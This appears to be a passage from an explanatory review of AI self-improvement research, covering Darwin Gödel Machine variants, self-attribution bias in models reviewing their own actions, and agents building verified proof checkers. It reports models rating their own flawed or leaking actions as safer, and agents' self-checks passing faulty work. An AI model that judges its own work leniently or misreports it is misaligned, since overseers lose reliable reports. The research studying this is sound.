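The problems also become harder as the agents improve. Once the best agent solves more than 30% of them, the fixed program retires some of the problems that every agent in that generation solved and adds new ones. It then retests the best agent on the new set and rescales later scores to keep them comparable. If that agent drops from 40% to 32%, the program multiplies later scores by 40/32 = 1.25.

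After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems that were not used in the search. The first agent had solved 12.7%, and the best agent from a run with a fixed set of problems solved 32.0%. The solve rate did not rise steadily across generations. Goedel-Architect, whose method people designed, solves 99.2% of the same 244 problems, so the evolved methods are far from the best available.

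Other systems can change different parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all of its descendants because the agent with the best score might not produce the best successors.

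The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluators change along with the agents. Li and colleagues say it is meant for tasks with no fixed right answer, whereas a mathematical proof is either valid or not. Many ordinary tasks may need an evaluator that can change, but this removes the fixed standard that made cheating hard for the Lean agents.

### How well agents check their own work

Proofs and benchmarks cover only part of what an agent does, so developers often ask the agent to review its own actions as well. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether language models judge an action differently when it appears to be their own. They used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had them rate code and other actions on a 10-point scale in three ways:

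- In the baseline, the model sees the action in a new conversation, as material that a user has supplied.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and a user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

In one test, GPT-5 rated its own solutions to programming problems, and the researchers ran each problem's tests to see which solutions worked. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working solution gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. It was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ratings rose mainly for the faulty solutions, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not correct the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's solutions, AUROC was 0.99 in both the previous-turn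 and same-turn formats, which presented the solutions as the rater's own.

Other tests used code with security flaws that a hidden instruction had led the model to write. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulation where models could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and 0 after apparently sending the email. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

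Telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect, usually changing the average rating by less than half a point. Where the action appeared in the conversation mattered much more. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it answered did not consistently help.

The effect was weaker and less consistent when the model had not produced the action and the conversation only made it look as if it had. Seven of the ten models rated essays they had not written as *more* harmful when the conversation presented the essays as theirs. A developer who tests a reviewer only on stored examples may therefore conclude that the format is harmless and miss the problem that appears when the model reviews its own work. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long working sessions is unknown. They suggest an easy remedy, which is to copy the action into a new conversation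 before asking for a rating.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives examples from a large software project in which AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, built programs that check the results of solvers. A solver is a program that looks for a solution to a set of constraints. Anyone can check a solution it finds, but when it reports that none exists, there is no solution to inspect, so the agents' programs check the solver's written justification instead. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, including about 45,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle. A person reviewed only the specifications, which state what the programs are supposed to do.

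The agents' own checks repeatedly passed on faulty work:

- One specification went through six separate reviews before the project froze it, and four of them found serious faults. The agents' validation program reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer constructed a false claim that the system certified as proved.
- Philipp's team made 18 deliberate changes to a program that reads input files. The agents' tests missed 15 of them, including three that could have led the system to accept false results. After the agents added 101 tests, they caught all 18.
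- A checker passed formal verification even after someone altered the part that prints its verdict, so it could have printed "verified" for a proof it had rejected. The agents then extended the verification to cover that part.

In later tests with planted defects, the verified checkers rejected every false proof in the set, but the ordinary tools that enforced the project's rules let some defects through until the agents repaired them. A fixed checker is therefore only as reliable as whatever prevents an agent from bypassing it. Someone also has to judge whether the specification expresses the intended goal, because a program can fully satisfy a badly chosen specification.

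The reviewers were mostly copies of the model that had done the work, running in separate conversations. They still found these faults, which fits the evidence that a new conversation helps. But copies of one model may share blind spots, and Philipp suggests using a different family of models for some of the checks. The project is also a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents' own checks fail.

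### Does self-improvement need an accurate self-model?

Poor self-judgment might limit how far a system can improve. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes that lasting self-improvement requires a system to cross an "introspection threshold". Above it, a system can describe the part to be improved completely enough, simulate how that part works and use the result to change it. If a system falls short, its improvement may stay partial, depend on outside help or turn into decline.

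The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines. He argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. A machine that reproduces itself needs a working part and a stored description of the whole machine. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs with this structure exist, and the paper uses it to construct a program that simulates its own source code.

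Zhang, Yuan and Zhang present the threshold as a hypothesis and call introspection a "candidate necessary condition" within their formal setting. They acknowledge that the theorem shows only that such a program can exist, not that language models work this way. They judge that current models have "quasi-introspection", meaning that the models can report on and monitor some of what they do but lack complete access to their own workings.

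The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a system can improve without crossing such a threshold. Its agents could read and edit their Python code, but had no description of the language model they relied on for most of their work. They also didn't need to predict accurately whether a change would help, because the benchmark tested it afterwards. Similarly, biological evolution can improve genes without any organism understanding them.

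The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't refute the hypothesis, which concerns *complete* and *autonomous* self-improvement, because it left its language model unchanged and relied on benchmarks that people had written. But if "complete" means that a system can deliberately redesign every part of itself, it almost follows by definition that the system needs a description of every part. The more important question is whether a system without such a description must eventually stop improving.

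The evidence offered for this is that many current methods of self-improvement level off. For example, language models that repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and can get worse without an outside check. This could be due to a poor self-model or to a lack of new information about which answers are right. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang themselves identify another cause, model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. They note that this could affect even a system with a perfect self-model.

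An accurate self-model would still be valuable where testing is expensive or dangerous, as with a rewrite that might disable the code that restores old versions. The delivery system would have to predict that result beforehand, and having its own source code would not be enough. To find out whether poor self-models make improvement level off, researchers could give two systems the same outside tests but give only one a better model of itself.
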